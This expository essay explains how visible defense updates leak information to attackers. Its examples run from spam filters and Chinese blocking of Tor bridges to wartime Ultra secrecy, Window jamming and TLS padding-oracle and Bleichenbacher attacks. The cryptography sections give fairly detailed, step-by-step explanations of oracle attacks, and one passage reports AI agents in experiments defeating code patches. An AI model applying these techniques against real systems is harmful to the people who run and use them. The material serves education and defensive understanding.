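# What Visible Defense Updates Reveal to Attackers

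## What a change in a defense tells an attacker

Defenders often change their defenses because of something an attacker did. Mail providers update their spam filters, software companies fix flaws, game publishers ban cheaters, and armies change their codes. An attacker who keeps trying can usually see that something has changed. A quick change limits the damage from the current attack, but it also lets the attacker know that the defender noticed, and often what the defender noticed, which can help the attacker improve the next attack.

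Suppose a seller advertises counterfeit watches on an online marketplace that forbids them. On Monday the seller tries five tricks to get past the site's filter: misspelling the brand name, putting the text inside a picture, hiding the link behind a shortened address, posting from an old account, and posting at three in the morning. All five work. On Tuesday evening the advertisements with text in pictures start to vanish as soon as they are posted, while the other four tricks still work. Without any message from the site, the seller can now be fairly sure that it noticed the pictures, that it has not noticed the other tricks (or has no remedy for them yet), and that it needs about a day to react.

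A *probe* is an attempt made mainly to learn how a defense behaves, rather than to succeed. The seller's Monday posts were partly probes and partly real advertisements, a common mixture. The *verdict* is the system's response to one attempt, in this case whether the advertisement appears. An *oracle* is any part of a system whose observable response an attacker can use to answer a question, often with a plain yes or no. An *update* is a change in the defense itself, such as a new rule, a retrained filter or a patch (a software change that closes a security flaw).

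*Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, treats a spam filter as this kind of oracle. The attacker submits one chosen message at a time and learns only whether the filter classifies it as good or bad. The attacker can succeed without reconstructing the filter, by finding one message that passes with few alterations. For filters that add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold, this takes a feasible number of queries.

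An attack is *active* if it uses feedback from the defense and *passive* if it has none. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured the difference for spammers who pad their messages with innocent words. A spammer who had no feedback but guessed well which words to add could get half of the blocked spam past either of two common filters with 150 added words or fewer, while 30 were enough for a spammer who could send test messages.

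An *adaptive attacker* chooses each attempt based on earlier responses. The watch seller is one, despite knowing nothing about the filter's design. Machine-learning researchers also use "adaptive attack" to mean an attack designed with full knowledge of the defense, as *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) does. An attacker with that knowledge may never need to send a probe.

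### The verdict, the difference and the timing

The seller used the verdict on each attempt, what the update changed in the defense, and the timing of the update.

Some defenses reveal nothing to attackers until the defender visibly acts on what the defense detects. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. Anyone who sees a comrade fall into the pit can walk around it next time. The camera can film intruder after intruder without any of them learning that it exists. But if the defender publishes a picture, intruders learn of the camera and may even work out from the angle where it hangs.

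An attacker can learn more from comparing the defense before and after an update than from a single verdict. If the seller had posted only on Tuesday, the missing picture advertisements could have broken a rule that was years old. Because the same trick worked on Monday, the seller knows that the rule is new. The seller also learns from seeing which tricks still work. With software, an attacker can often compare the old and new code line by line, a technique called patch comparison.

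The best measurements of what timing reveals come from internet censorship. Here the censor is the defender and the people evading it are the attackers, though readers may sympathize with the attackers. Many people use Tor, an anonymity network, to evade censorship. When its ordinary entrances are blocked, they can connect through relays called bridges. Tor's browser comes with a built-in list of bridges that any censor can read. In *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, Fifield and Tsai (2016) timed how long new bridges on that list stayed reachable from China, reasoning that the delay would show where the censor looks and whether its updates are manual or automatic.

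*Detecting Censor Detection* (Fifield, Tsai and Zhong, 2017) extended the test to about a year, with a connection attempt every 20 minutes. China's firewall blocked the first six batches of bridges 7, 2, 18, 10, 35 and 6 days after the public release of the browser version that contained them. It never blocked a batch before release, although the addresses were already in a public bug tracker and public source code. So the censor was probably watching only the releases. All six blocks came on weekdays between 10:00 and 17:00 Chinese time, which suggests that a person did some of the work.

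One bridge happened to be offline on the day the censor blocked others from its batch, and it was still reachable when it came back. A censor reading the browser's built-in list would have blocked it too, so the researchers concluded that the censor was running the browser and noting which addresses it contacted.

In October 2016, the censor began blocking new bridges before release, soon after their addresses entered the source code. The researchers had added two bridges to the code at the same time, one as a normal line and one as a "commented-out" line, which the program ignores but any human reader can see. The censor blocked the first but did not block the second until the developers activated its line, so it was evidently using a script to read the file.

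Fifield and colleagues acknowledge that, with only six blocks, the office-hours pattern could be coincidence. The conclusion about releases is firmer because the order of events was the same all six times. The researchers drew these inferences without access to the censor's systems, using only what they had published, when they had published it, and when connections failed.

### What a fast update is worth to the attacker

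Knowing when a defense changed can help an attacker work out what changed. Suppose that attempts begin to fail after an update, and the attacker can think of 1,000 possible reasons. Testing them one at a time could take 999 attempts. A much quicker method is to include half of the suspect features in a single attempt and leave out the rest. If the defense blocks the attempt, the cause is among the included features; otherwise, it is among those left out. Each test halves the list, so one reason is left after ten tests. No method can guarantee an answer in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.

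The date of an update narrows the possible reasons further. If the attacker used only 8 tactics in the week before the update, and one of them prompted it, the attacker can rule out the other 992 reasons without testing anything, then identify the right one in three tests. If the update came only after a period in which the attacker used 250 tactics, the attacker needs eight tests.

| What the attacker knows | Candidates | Tests by halving | Tests one at a time, at most |
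|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about timing | 1,000 | 10 | 999 |
| Update came after 250 tactics | 250 | 8 | 249 |
| Update came after 8 tactics | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The attacker therefore also learns from the speed of an update. The fast update saved the attacker seven tests out of ten, and the slow one saved two. An attacker who cannot combine features in one attempt needs at most 7 tests after the fast update and at most 249 after the slow one. If the attacker uses one new tactic a day and the defender always reacts within a day, the date of the update alone identifies the tactic, and the attacker needs no tests.

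Delaying a change helps the defender only if the attacker doesn't know how long the delay was. A defender who always waits thirty days gains little, because an attacker who logs their tactics can look up what they did thirty days earlier. Irregular delays make it harder to identify the tactic that prompted the change. If delays ranged from 2 to 35 days, as with the Chinese firewall, the attacker would have to consider about five weeks of tactics.

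The calculation assumes that there is a single cause and that every test gives a correct answer, but real cases often break these assumptions. Two causes among 1,000 candidates make 499,500 possible pairs, which raises the minimum from ten tests to nineteen. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random, each test yields a little over half as much information, and the attacker needs nearly twice as many tests.

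The assumption most likely to fail, though, is that the attacker's own attempts prompted the update. Most defenses face many attackers at once and also change for reasons unrelated to any of them. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), a study of the Firefox browser, describes security fixes appearing in the public code amid a "thundering herd" of other changes, so that an attacker must first work out which changes matter. An attacker who wrongly assumes their attempts caused an update will search a list of eight candidates that does not contain the answer. They can discover the mistake with one more test, trying the surviving candidate alone to see whether it is blocked.

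An update can also make an attacker's knowledge out of date. Swire imagines a defender who fills in the old pits every night and digs new ones at random, so that even a perfect map of yesterday's pits is useless. Changing passwords and encryption keys works this way. Under the marketplace's new rule, by contrast, everything the seller knew about the other four tricks is still true.

### The cost of waiting

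Delay is still not a good policy in general, because the harm continues every day without an update and may grow. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) that spreads from each stolen account to its owner's friends, so that an attack can grow exponentially within a couple of hours. Stein, Chen and Mangla therefore prefer a filter with a 2 percent rate of false alarms today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000.

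People who deal with intruders inside computer networks are often advised not to act right away. CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, summarized joint guidance from five countries that lists acting on affected systems too early as a common mistake in incident response, since the intruder may notice and change tactics. Blocking the intruder's servers at once also prevents the defender from watching what the intruder does through them.

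Both pieces of advice can be right, because the quantities differ from case to case. Let *h* be the harm done per day and *d* the number of days by which the defender could delay. Let *F* be the later loss caused by what the attacker learns from a fast update, and *S* the corresponding loss after a slow one. Acting fast is then the better choice when

*h* × *d* > *F* − *S*.

In words, the defender should act fast if the harm this prevents exceeds the value of what the attacker learns from the speed. In the example above, the slow update forced the attacker to run five extra tests. If a test is a free e-mail, five tests are worth very little and the defender should act at once. If each test uses up a stolen account that took a month to acquire, or carries some risk of arrest, five tests may be enough to make the attacker give up. Most of the difficulty in real cases is in estimating *F*, which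 the defender usually cannot observe. Game theorists have developed more exact versions of this comparison.

### Closing a hole and blocking a tactic

The size of *F* depends heavily on what the update does. Some updates fix a flaw completely. If a program crashes on overlong input and the developers add a correct length check, an attacker may learn exactly where the flaw was and still be unable to exploit it on an updated machine, though the knowledge may still help against machines that haven't been updated. Other updates block one tactic but leave the underlying opportunity in place. The watch seller who can no longer put text in pictures can put it in a video, and knowing exactly what the site blocked makes it easier to choose the next trick.

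The phishers on Facebook began with messages that had predictable subject lines, and the company filtered those. They then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded by using signals that were harder to change, including the network addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers. Stein and colleagues conclude that defenders should target the features that are hardest for attackers to change, even when another feature would make the filter more accurate. Such an update doesn't stop attackers permanently, but it makes their next move harder.

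Defenders can find it hard to know in advance which sort of update they have made. In experiments with AI agents, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) counted 117 rounds in which the defender changed the source code, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit (the input or code that made use of the flaw) no longer worked. The attacker read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack. The rounds belonged to continuing sessions, so they are not 115 independent failures, but they do show that blocking the old attack may not stop the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a fix for one flaw can also signal that the software is open to a class of similar attacks, which attackers may then find before the vendor does.

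*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models defense against both a finite set of attacks and one that keeps growing. In the finite case, there are *N* possible attacks, and in every round the defender has at least a probability ε of discovering each attack that still works. If every discovery leads to an effective repair and later changes never undo a repair, the probability that any attack still works after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. For 1,000 attacks and a 5 percent chance of discovery per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure that none is left. If the set keeps growing, the model guarantees only that the defender will eventually deal with any particular attack, and there may still be some working attack at every moment. An update that repairs a whole family of attacks improves the defender's odds in both cases.

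The blocking of Tor bridges in China shows both a narrow update and a broad one. At first the Chinese firewall blocked each bridge by its address and port, the number that separates services on one machine. The operators opened another port on the same machine, and the bridge worked again until the next block. The second time they did this on a large scale, the censor began to block entire addresses, including ports the operators had reserved for the next release. The change also cut off some bridges in the Android version of Tor, which the censor had previously ignored. By the end of December 2016, the censor had blocked every bridge in the test by its whole address, and the operators needed new addresses to add more.

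## Codebreaking and radar jamming in the Second World War

The Chinese censor could block a Tor bridge whenever it liked and lose little, but a government that reads its enemy's messages has more to lose when it acts. During the Second World War, British codebreakers often knew within hours where German submarines were and when supply ships would sail. Each ship the British sank using that knowledge gave Germany reason to suspect that its ciphers were unsafe, and Germany could respond with an update, such as a new codebook or a better machine. Much like a defender who has noticed an intruder, Britain had to decide whether to do anything its enemy could see.

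The German forces relied mainly on Enigma, a cipher machine with rotating wheels whose settings operators changed every day. The codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, and produced intelligence that the British called Ultra.

### Giving the enemy another explanation

Rommel's army in North Africa depended on ships from Italy for its fuel and ammunition. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley from 1939 to 1946 and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, explained in a talk how the British attacked those ships without revealing their codebreaking (*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, 1993). He said commanders first sent an aircraft or submarine to where it would see the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew radioed the sighting, and the British attacked only after the Germans and Italians had intercepted the report.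 The enemy concluded that Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

Hinsley was speaking half a century after the events, and some of his figures are imprecise. He said that the British sank 60 percent of the shipping just before the battle of Alamein in October 1942. His lecture from the previous year, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), put that October's losses at 45 percent of the cargo. It also explains that the shipping intelligence came largely from an Italian machine cipher, which Bletchley broke in the summer of 1941, not from Enigma.

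The staged sighting worked because it made the sinking look ordinary. Suppose a sinking with no aircraft in sight is ten times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is safe. One such loss should make the enemy very suspicious. If a sinking after a sighting is only 1.2 times as likely, one loss is weak evidence of a break. But twenty of them multiply the odds that the cipher is broken by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, if each is independent evidence. Cover stories therefore slow the enemy's learning but may not stop it. The Germans and Italians explained the growing number of losses by overestimating the British forces.

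In the Atlantic, the British used decrypts mainly to steer convoys away from the U-boats, the German submarines. This risked exposing the codebreaking, because more and more U-boats were at sea and they were seeing fewer convoys. The British spread a rumour that they had a radar able to detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away, and told their airmen to repeat it if the Germans captured and questioned them. According to Hinsley, a German inquiry asked whether Enigma was at fault, but the cipher specialists said it could not be, and the inquiry blamed radar. The U.S. Navy's *German Naval Communication Intelligence* records that in August 1943 the German navy set up a section to study how the Allies were locating U-boats, by radar and by other devices.

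The rumour was easier to believe because it was partly true. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) compares the accounts of two men who had tracked U-boats, one for Britain and one for the United States, and a German naval historian. By the spring of 1943, Allied escorts and aircraft had a new and much better radar, and escorts could also take bearings on a U-boat's radio signals. Kenneth Knowles, the American, recalled that his side used Ultra more directly against submarines than the British did, but always with a sighting or a radio bearing as cover.

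When nobody could supply a cover story in time, the intelligence went unused, according to *Enigma cipher machine*, a history-teaching resource.

German officials investigated the security of their ciphers several times, particularly after successful attacks on U-boats, but never concluded that the Allies had broken Enigma. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, later said he had feared "time and again" that they had, according to *Enigma*, an economist's study of the U-boat campaign (Oehlen, 2025). His experts had counted the machine's possible settings, about 160 trillion by one count, and assumed that no one could search them fast enough to be useful. They did not imagine that Bletchley Park had built machines for this purpose.

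The Germans updated their signal security even when they suspected a breach but had no proof. They disguised the map references in their signals from November 1941, and late in the war they gave individual ships their own ciphers, which Bletchley could not break quickly.

Germany had a similar secret and lost it through carelessness. Its naval codebreakers were reading many of the Allied signals that routed convoys. In 1943 Bletchley decrypted a German message to U-boats that referred to the codebreakers' findings. The Allies changed their ciphers, and from June the German codebreakers learned little more of use.

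### The blackout of 1942

At the start of February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats moved to a separate cipher, which the Germans called Triton, and switched from a three-wheel Enigma to a four-wheel one. Each wheel has 26 positions, so the fourth multiplied the number of starting positions by 26. Bletchley could not read the traffic again until December. Hinsley and later historians date the fourth wheel to February 1942. Jürgen Rohwer, the historian in the 1977 discussion, dated it to March 1943, when Bletchley lost the traffic for about ten days.

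Rohwer counted what share of the convoys on the North Atlantic route the U-boats managed to intercept.

| Period | What Bletchley could read | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | U-boat signals with little delay | 4% |
| Rest of 1941 | U-boat signals with short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | Almost no Atlantic U-boat signals until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | U-boat signals again, often with little delay | 20% |

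The number of U-boats does not explain the pattern. About 24 were on the route in late 1942, only a few more than in late 1941, and in January 1943 the rate fell although the number had risen to 40. But the Germans were also reading more convoy signals by late 1942, which may explain some of the difference between 1941 and 1942. The blackout made less difference in the first half of 1942, when most U-boats were hunting off the American coast and needed fewer radio instructions.

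The separate cipher, the update that hurt Bletchley most, was probably not a reaction to anything the British did with Ultra. Beesly and colleagues say one reason for it was growing radio traffic, since sending too many messages on the same settings makes those settings less secure. An attacker can therefore lose access even without acting on what it has learned. Fears of compromise did prompt the new codebook, the disguised map references and some early work on the machine.

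### The Coventry story

The most famous story about protecting Ultra is false. German bombers devastated Coventry on the night of 14–15 November 1940. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham claimed that the British knew about the raid in advance from decrypts, and that Churchill forbade any measures to defend the city in case the Germans realized their cipher was being read (*Bletchley Park and ULTRA*). Winterbotham relied on memory, and Rohwer (1979) found many of his facts unreliable, especially on matters outside his own duties.

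Decrypts showed that the Luftwaffe was planning a large operation by moonlight. The Air Ministry used the bearings in one message to work out three places that German navigation beams might point to: Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. No decrypt gave a clear date and target. The British strengthened Coventry's defences and took measures against the bomber force, but these did little to stop more than 400 aircraft on a clear night. Hinsley saw no substance in claims that Ultra was of any use during the Blitz.

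### Window

In the same years Britain was holding back a much simpler secret, strips of paper backed with aluminium foil, code-named Window. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects the signal strongly, so a falling bundle of strips looks much like a bomber on the screen. The German Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns and night fighters, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres could swamp it. British scientists had demonstrated the effect in trials by the spring of 1942.

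The RAF waited more than a year to use the strips. Anyone who picked them up in a field could work out how they jammed radar, and the radars that defended Britain at night were vulnerable too. Fighter Command and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that Britain might lose more than it gained. Meanwhile, German guns and fighters were using radar to shoot down British bombers.

By the summer of 1943, much of the German bomber force was busy in Russia and the Mediterranean, and Britain was acquiring radars that were less affected by foil. Churchill approved the use of foil in July. On the night of 24–25 July, the RAF sent 791 bombers to Hamburg and lost 12, or 1.5 percent. It had lost about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city, and at that rate it would have lost about 47 aircraft that night. The raids on Hamburg over the following days killed more than 30,000 people.

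German engineers had already tested the same device, foil strips they called Düppel after the place near Berlin where they ran trials. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, stopped the work in case the British heard of it and copied it. Both governments were therefore hiding the idea from an enemy who had already thought of it. Göring's ban also discouraged work on protecting German radar against the strips.

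The Germans adapted quickly to Window. They sent fighters to search by eye over the lit-up target and broadcast a running commentary to guide others towards the stream of bombers. By early 1944 many of their night fighters carried a new radar, the SN-2. Its wavelength was several times longer, so the existing strips had little effect on it. The RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg on the night of 30–31 March 1944. In July 1944 a German night fighter landed in England by mistake with its SN-2 intact, and the British examined the set and cut their foil to match its wavelength. The Luftwaffe had begun to drop Düppel, its own version of Window, over England in October 1943, when it had few bombers left to protect.

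### The value of waiting

Governments face the same problem when deciding whether to act on a decrypt and whether to drop foil. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled this problem in general form in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), which considers broken codes, double agents, spies and new weapons. A government can usually exploit these only by risking their discovery. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the model to secret software flaws. Game publishers who delay their bans on cheaters face a related choice.

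The model divides time into periods, such as years, and needs four quantities:

- The *stakes* are what the owner of the secret would gain by using it in the current period. The owner knows today's stakes but only the probabilities of later ones.
- *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that the secret will still work next period if the owner does not use it now.
- *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner does use it now.
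- The *discount*, *w*, is what a gain of 1 next period is worth today. At *w* = 0.9, it is worth 0.9.

The owner picks a threshold *T* and uses the secret whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let *q* be the chance that they are, and *G* their average when they are. Let *V* be the value of having the secret at the start of a period, before the stakes are known. With probability *q* the owner acts, gains *G* on average, and keeps the secret with probability *S*. That branch is worth *G* + *wSV*. With probability 1 − *q* the owner waits, which is worth *wPV*. So

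*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

Moving every term with *V* to the left gives *V*(1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)) = *qG*, and therefore

*V* = *qG* / (1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)).

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each period, *w* = 0.9, and an unused secret never expires (*P* = 1). The formula then gives these values for a secret that never survives use and for one that survives use nine times in ten.

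| Act on a roll of | *q* | *G* | *V* if *S* = 0 | *V* if *S* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 18.42 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 3.92 | **19.05** |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.29 | 18.75 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | 4.55 | 17.24 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | **4.58** | 14.10 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 4.00 | 8.70 |

The owner of the fragile secret should wait for a 5 or a 6, while the owner of the stealthy one should act on anything except a 1. Using the secret lowers its chance of survival from *P* to *S*, so acting today reduces future gains by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. The owner should act when the stakes exceed that loss, which is 0.9 × 1 × 4.58, or about 4.1, for the fragile secret and 0.9 × 0.1 × 19.05, or about 1.7, for the stealthy one.

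The table also shows why the British took such trouble over reconnaissance flights. With *S* = 0, the gap between the best and worst thresholds is about one point, while raising *S* from 0 to 0.9 adds more than fourteen points. A cover story that makes a secret much more likely to survive use therefore helps far more than good timing.

Low persistence, by contrast, favors early use. Axelrod and Iliev find that when *P* is 0.1 and *S* is half of that, the owner should use the secret at once, whatever the stakes, because it will probably be gone next year. They expect a busy market in software flaws to also favor early use, because the more people search, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

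Waiting makes more sense when stakes are occasionally very large. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the fragile secret should wait for the 32, which takes six periods on average. But it is possible to wait too long. In a dice game Axelrod describes, where waiting costs money, a player who waits for a 3 or better makes $8.25 on average, while one who takes the first roll makes $7 and one who insists on a 6 loses $3.

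### What the formula leaves out

The first practical difficulty is that nobody knows *P* or *S*. Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and argue that it had low persistence because it relied on four unknown flaws at once, so its makers were right to hurry. Yet their own benchmark is that other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two browsers within three years. If Stuxnet's flaws were similar and independent, and rediscovery was the only danger, the chance of all four lasting three years would have been at least 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. It is too easy to choose parameters after the fact that fit what the attackers did.

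In the dice example, misjudging *S* loses more value when it makes the owner too cautious. An owner who mistakes a stealthy secret for a fragile one, and so waits for a 5, loses about 26 percent of the secret's value. An owner who makes the opposite mistake, and uses a fragile secret on a 2 or better, loses about 14 percent.

Using Window would have exhausted its value and might also have taught the Luftwaffe to blind British radar. Axelrod and Iliev would subtract that second loss from the gain from acting. This is reasonable, but it makes the gain depend on what the enemy can do with the lesson. The bombers had needed protection all along, so the main thing that changed between 1942 and 1943 was the size of that loss.

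A deeper problem is that *S* and *P* are fixed numbers, while a real enemy thinks about what it sees. Suppose a German staff officer wonders whether the British are reading his cipher. If he believes they would act only on a 5 or a 6, he learns nothing from a quiet year with stakes of 3, because he would expect quiet either way. If he believes they would act on anything above a 1, he concludes from the same year that the cipher is safe. The British therefore do best when the enemy overestimates their impatience. Axelrod and Iliev draw the lesson for defenders that calm while the stakes are low is poor evidence of security.

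Such an officer could also test whether the British were reading the cipher, rather than wait for evidence. He could send an enciphered message saying that a tanker would refuel submarines at some empty spot in the ocean, and see whether British aircraft turned up. The formula doesn't account for an enemy who runs tests like this.

Oehlen's two-period model includes the enemy's reasoning. The Germans do not know whether the Allies have superior intelligence. They see how many ships escape or how many U-boats sink, with some random noise, and pay for a security upgrade if the result looks too good to be luck. The Allies therefore do less in the first period than they could, and hold back most where the noise is low, because a suspicious result stands out there. The Germans knew exactly how many U-boats they had lost but had only a rough idea of how many merchant ships they ought to have found,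 so the model predicts that the Allies would save ships freely and sink U-boats sparingly. Game theorists study longer versions as repeated games in which one player knows something the other does not.

To test the prediction, Oehlen matched 43,272 decrypted messages, from December 1942 to the end of the war, with the daily records of 676 U-boats. In the days after a decrypt revealed a U-boat's position, its rate of sinking merchant ships fell by about 80 percent. The U-boat's chance of surviving the next five days fell by only 1.1 percentage points, which is roughly one U-boat sunk for every 90 decrypts that gave a position.

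Oehlen accepts that restraint is only part of the explanation. Turning a convoy takes only a radio message, but sinking a submarine takes a ship or aircraft within reach and a target that has not moved or dived. He finds that decrypts became deadlier for U-boats later in the war, as the model predicts when there is less future intelligence to protect, but Allied weapons were also improving. American forces also acted on decrypts more decisively than the British. Oehlen attributes this to Britain's greater dependence on the Atlantic supply line, though it could equally reflect differences in equipment and command.

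The documents give firmer evidence that restraint was at least the policy. An Admiralty directive forbade any tactical operation that might make the enemy suspicious and so endanger the source. In 1944, after a run of successful attacks, Andrew Cunningham, the head of the Royal Navy, advised suspending operations against U-boats for a time. It is still unclear how often commanders followed such advice, and Oehlen knows of no systematic history of the targets they let go.

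## Error messages in encrypted connections

A German officer who tested his cipher with a false signal would have used his enemy's reaction to answer a yes-or-no question. Attackers can use a computer's responses in the same way, and can repeat the test millions of times. Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have shown that a server can reveal a secret message just by reporting that other messages are badly formatted. Programmers have repeatedly fixed this flaw, but for two decades researchers kept finding ways around the fixes.

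*Reaction Attacks Against Several Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Hall, Goldberg and Schneier, 1999) named the general method. In a reaction attack, the attacker alters an intercepted message, sends it to someone who holds the key, and watches whether it still decrypts, rather than breaking the cipher. One of the systems the paper attacked was McEliece's. Its sender deliberately adds *t* errors to the message, and the key holder can correct up to *t*. The attacker flips successive bits until the receiver asks for the message again, which means it now contains exactly *t* + 1 errors. The attacker then flips each bit of that altered message individually. If the message decrypts again, that bit was an error; if not, it was correct. With *n* bits this takes at most *n* + 2*t* attempts, or 1,124 for a message of 1,024 bits with 50 errors.

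### Bleichenbacher's attack

The best-known attack of this kind was a year older and affected TLS (originally called SSL), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In the 1990s, a browser usually began a connection by choosing a secret number, from which both sides would derive their other keys. The browser added random padding to the number in a fixed format that began with the bytes 0 and 2, encrypted the result with the server's public RSA key and sent it. If the server decrypted a message and found a different format, it returned an error. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998) showed that an attacker could use this error to recover the secret number.

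RSA allows anyone to multiply an encrypted number by a factor of their choice without decrypting it. The result is the remainder when the product is divided by a large public number. Suppose the public number is 1,000 and correctly formatted numbers run from 200 to 299. An attacker intercepts a browser's encrypted secret, which must be in that range, and multiplies the secret by 5 without decrypting it. The server accepts the result. Five times the secret is between 1,000 and 1,495, and the only values there with a remainder from 200 to 299 are 1,200 to 1,299, so the secret is between 240 and 259. One acceptance has reduced a hundred candidates to twenty, and further multiples narrow the range until one number is left.

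With a real key the server rejects nearly every multiple, so the attack needs many messages. Bleichenbacher's tests took between 300,000 and 2 million.

### One byte at a time

After the opening exchange, the two sides encrypt their traffic with shared keys, in blocks of 8 or 16 bytes. If the last block is three bytes short, the sender fills it with three bytes of value 3. Valid padding is 1, or 2 2, or 3 3 3, and so on. Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) how an attacker can read a whole message if the server reveals whether padding is valid.

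His attack works on a common mode of encryption, cipher block chaining (CBC). The receiver runs each encrypted block through the cipher, then combines the result with the previous encrypted block using an operation called XOR. If an attacker flips a bit in the previous block, the same bit flips in the decrypted text. The attacker can therefore make precise changes to text they cannot read, and they use these changes to recover a block.

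1. They send the server two blocks: a copy of the previous encrypted block, which they will alter, and the block they want to read.
2. They try all the possible values for the last byte of the copy. The server reports bad padding for almost all of them.
3. When the server accepts the padding, the last decrypted byte is almost certainly 1. Suppose the secret byte is the letter S, which is 01010011 in binary. The server accepts when the attacker has flipped the bits marked in 01010010, because that turns S into 00000001. The attacker knows which bits they flipped, so they can work backwards to S.
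4. They now set the last byte to 2 and vary the byte before it until the server accepts 2 2. Then they set the last two bytes to 3 and continue leftwards.

Sometimes the padding in step 3 is valid because the text happens to end in 2 2. The attacker can check for this by changing the second-to-last byte and trying again.

Guessing each byte takes at most 256 tries and about 128 on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,000. Guessing the whole block at once would mean searching 256¹⁶ possibilities, a number with 39 digits. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted by Rescorla (2003), in a mailing-list reply to the *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, pointed out that guessing one position at a time makes the attack "linear instead of exponential".

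### From error messages to response times

To detect altered messages, a TLS sender attached an authentication tag, a short code computed from the message and a secret key, which an attacker without the key could not produce. But the sender added padding after computing the tag, so the receiver had to remove the padding before checking the tag. An altered message could therefore cause either a padding error or a tag error, and the type of error revealed to the attacker whether the padding was valid.

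The programmers of OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, responded by sending the same error for bad padding and a bad tag. The server still replied sooner when the padding was bad, because it skipped the tag check. In *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003), Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues measured average response times of 21.57 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.63 for a bad tag. They had widened the gap by sending very long messages, whose tags take longer to check.

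Any error ended the TLS session, so the researchers needed a secret that a program would send repeatedly, and they chose an e-mail password. Microsoft's Outlook Express logged in separately for each mail folder, every five minutes by default, and continued to do so despite the errors. The researchers calculated that an attacker who used a dictionary to try likely letters first would have an even chance of recovering an eight-character password after 166 sessions. The attacker had to be close to the server on the network, and the researchers had to make the server require CBC, which Outlook did not use by default.

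OpenSSL's *Timing-based attacks on SSL/TLS with CBC encryption* (2003) announced the next repair, which was to check the tag even when the padding was bad. The amount of work in the check still varied. The tag algorithm processes data in 64-byte chunks. When the padding is bad, the server cannot tell where the message ends, so the TLS standard advised programmers to treat the message as having no padding. Removing valid padding shortens a message, and at certain lengths the check then needs one fewer chunk.

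In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson used this timing difference of less than a microsecond to build an attack. An attacker on the same local network needed about 8.4 million sessions to recover a 16-byte block. They estimated that an attacker who used malicious code in the victim's browser to open the sessions would need about 8,000 for each byte of a login cookie. Every TLS implementation they examined was vulnerable to at least one attack.

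Random delays, the obvious remedy, are surprisingly ineffective. An attacker can time a server's answer to the same question as often as they can open new sessions, and averaging *n* measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √*n*. Doubling the noise therefore only forces them to take four times as many measurements. Irregular delays are more useful before a filter update, which happens only once.

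OpenSSL's 2013 fix made the server do the same amount of work whatever the padding, and took about 500 lines of new code. AlFardan and Paterson had tried a simpler version, but in one test it still left a timing gap of 0.32 microseconds, down from about 2.5.

### The return of the 1998 flaw

The designers of TLS kept the RSA exchange that Bleichenbacher had attacked and added a countermeasure. A server that receives a badly formatted secret replaces it with a random one and continues the handshake. The connection then fails a few steps later with the same error an attacker would get for a well-formatted secret they don't know.

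This removed the telltale error only where programmers implemented it correctly, and many did not. In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) scanned public servers and found some that reset the connection for one kind of message and let it time out for another. Others sent the correct error twice. They found vulnerable servers under 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, and demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key.

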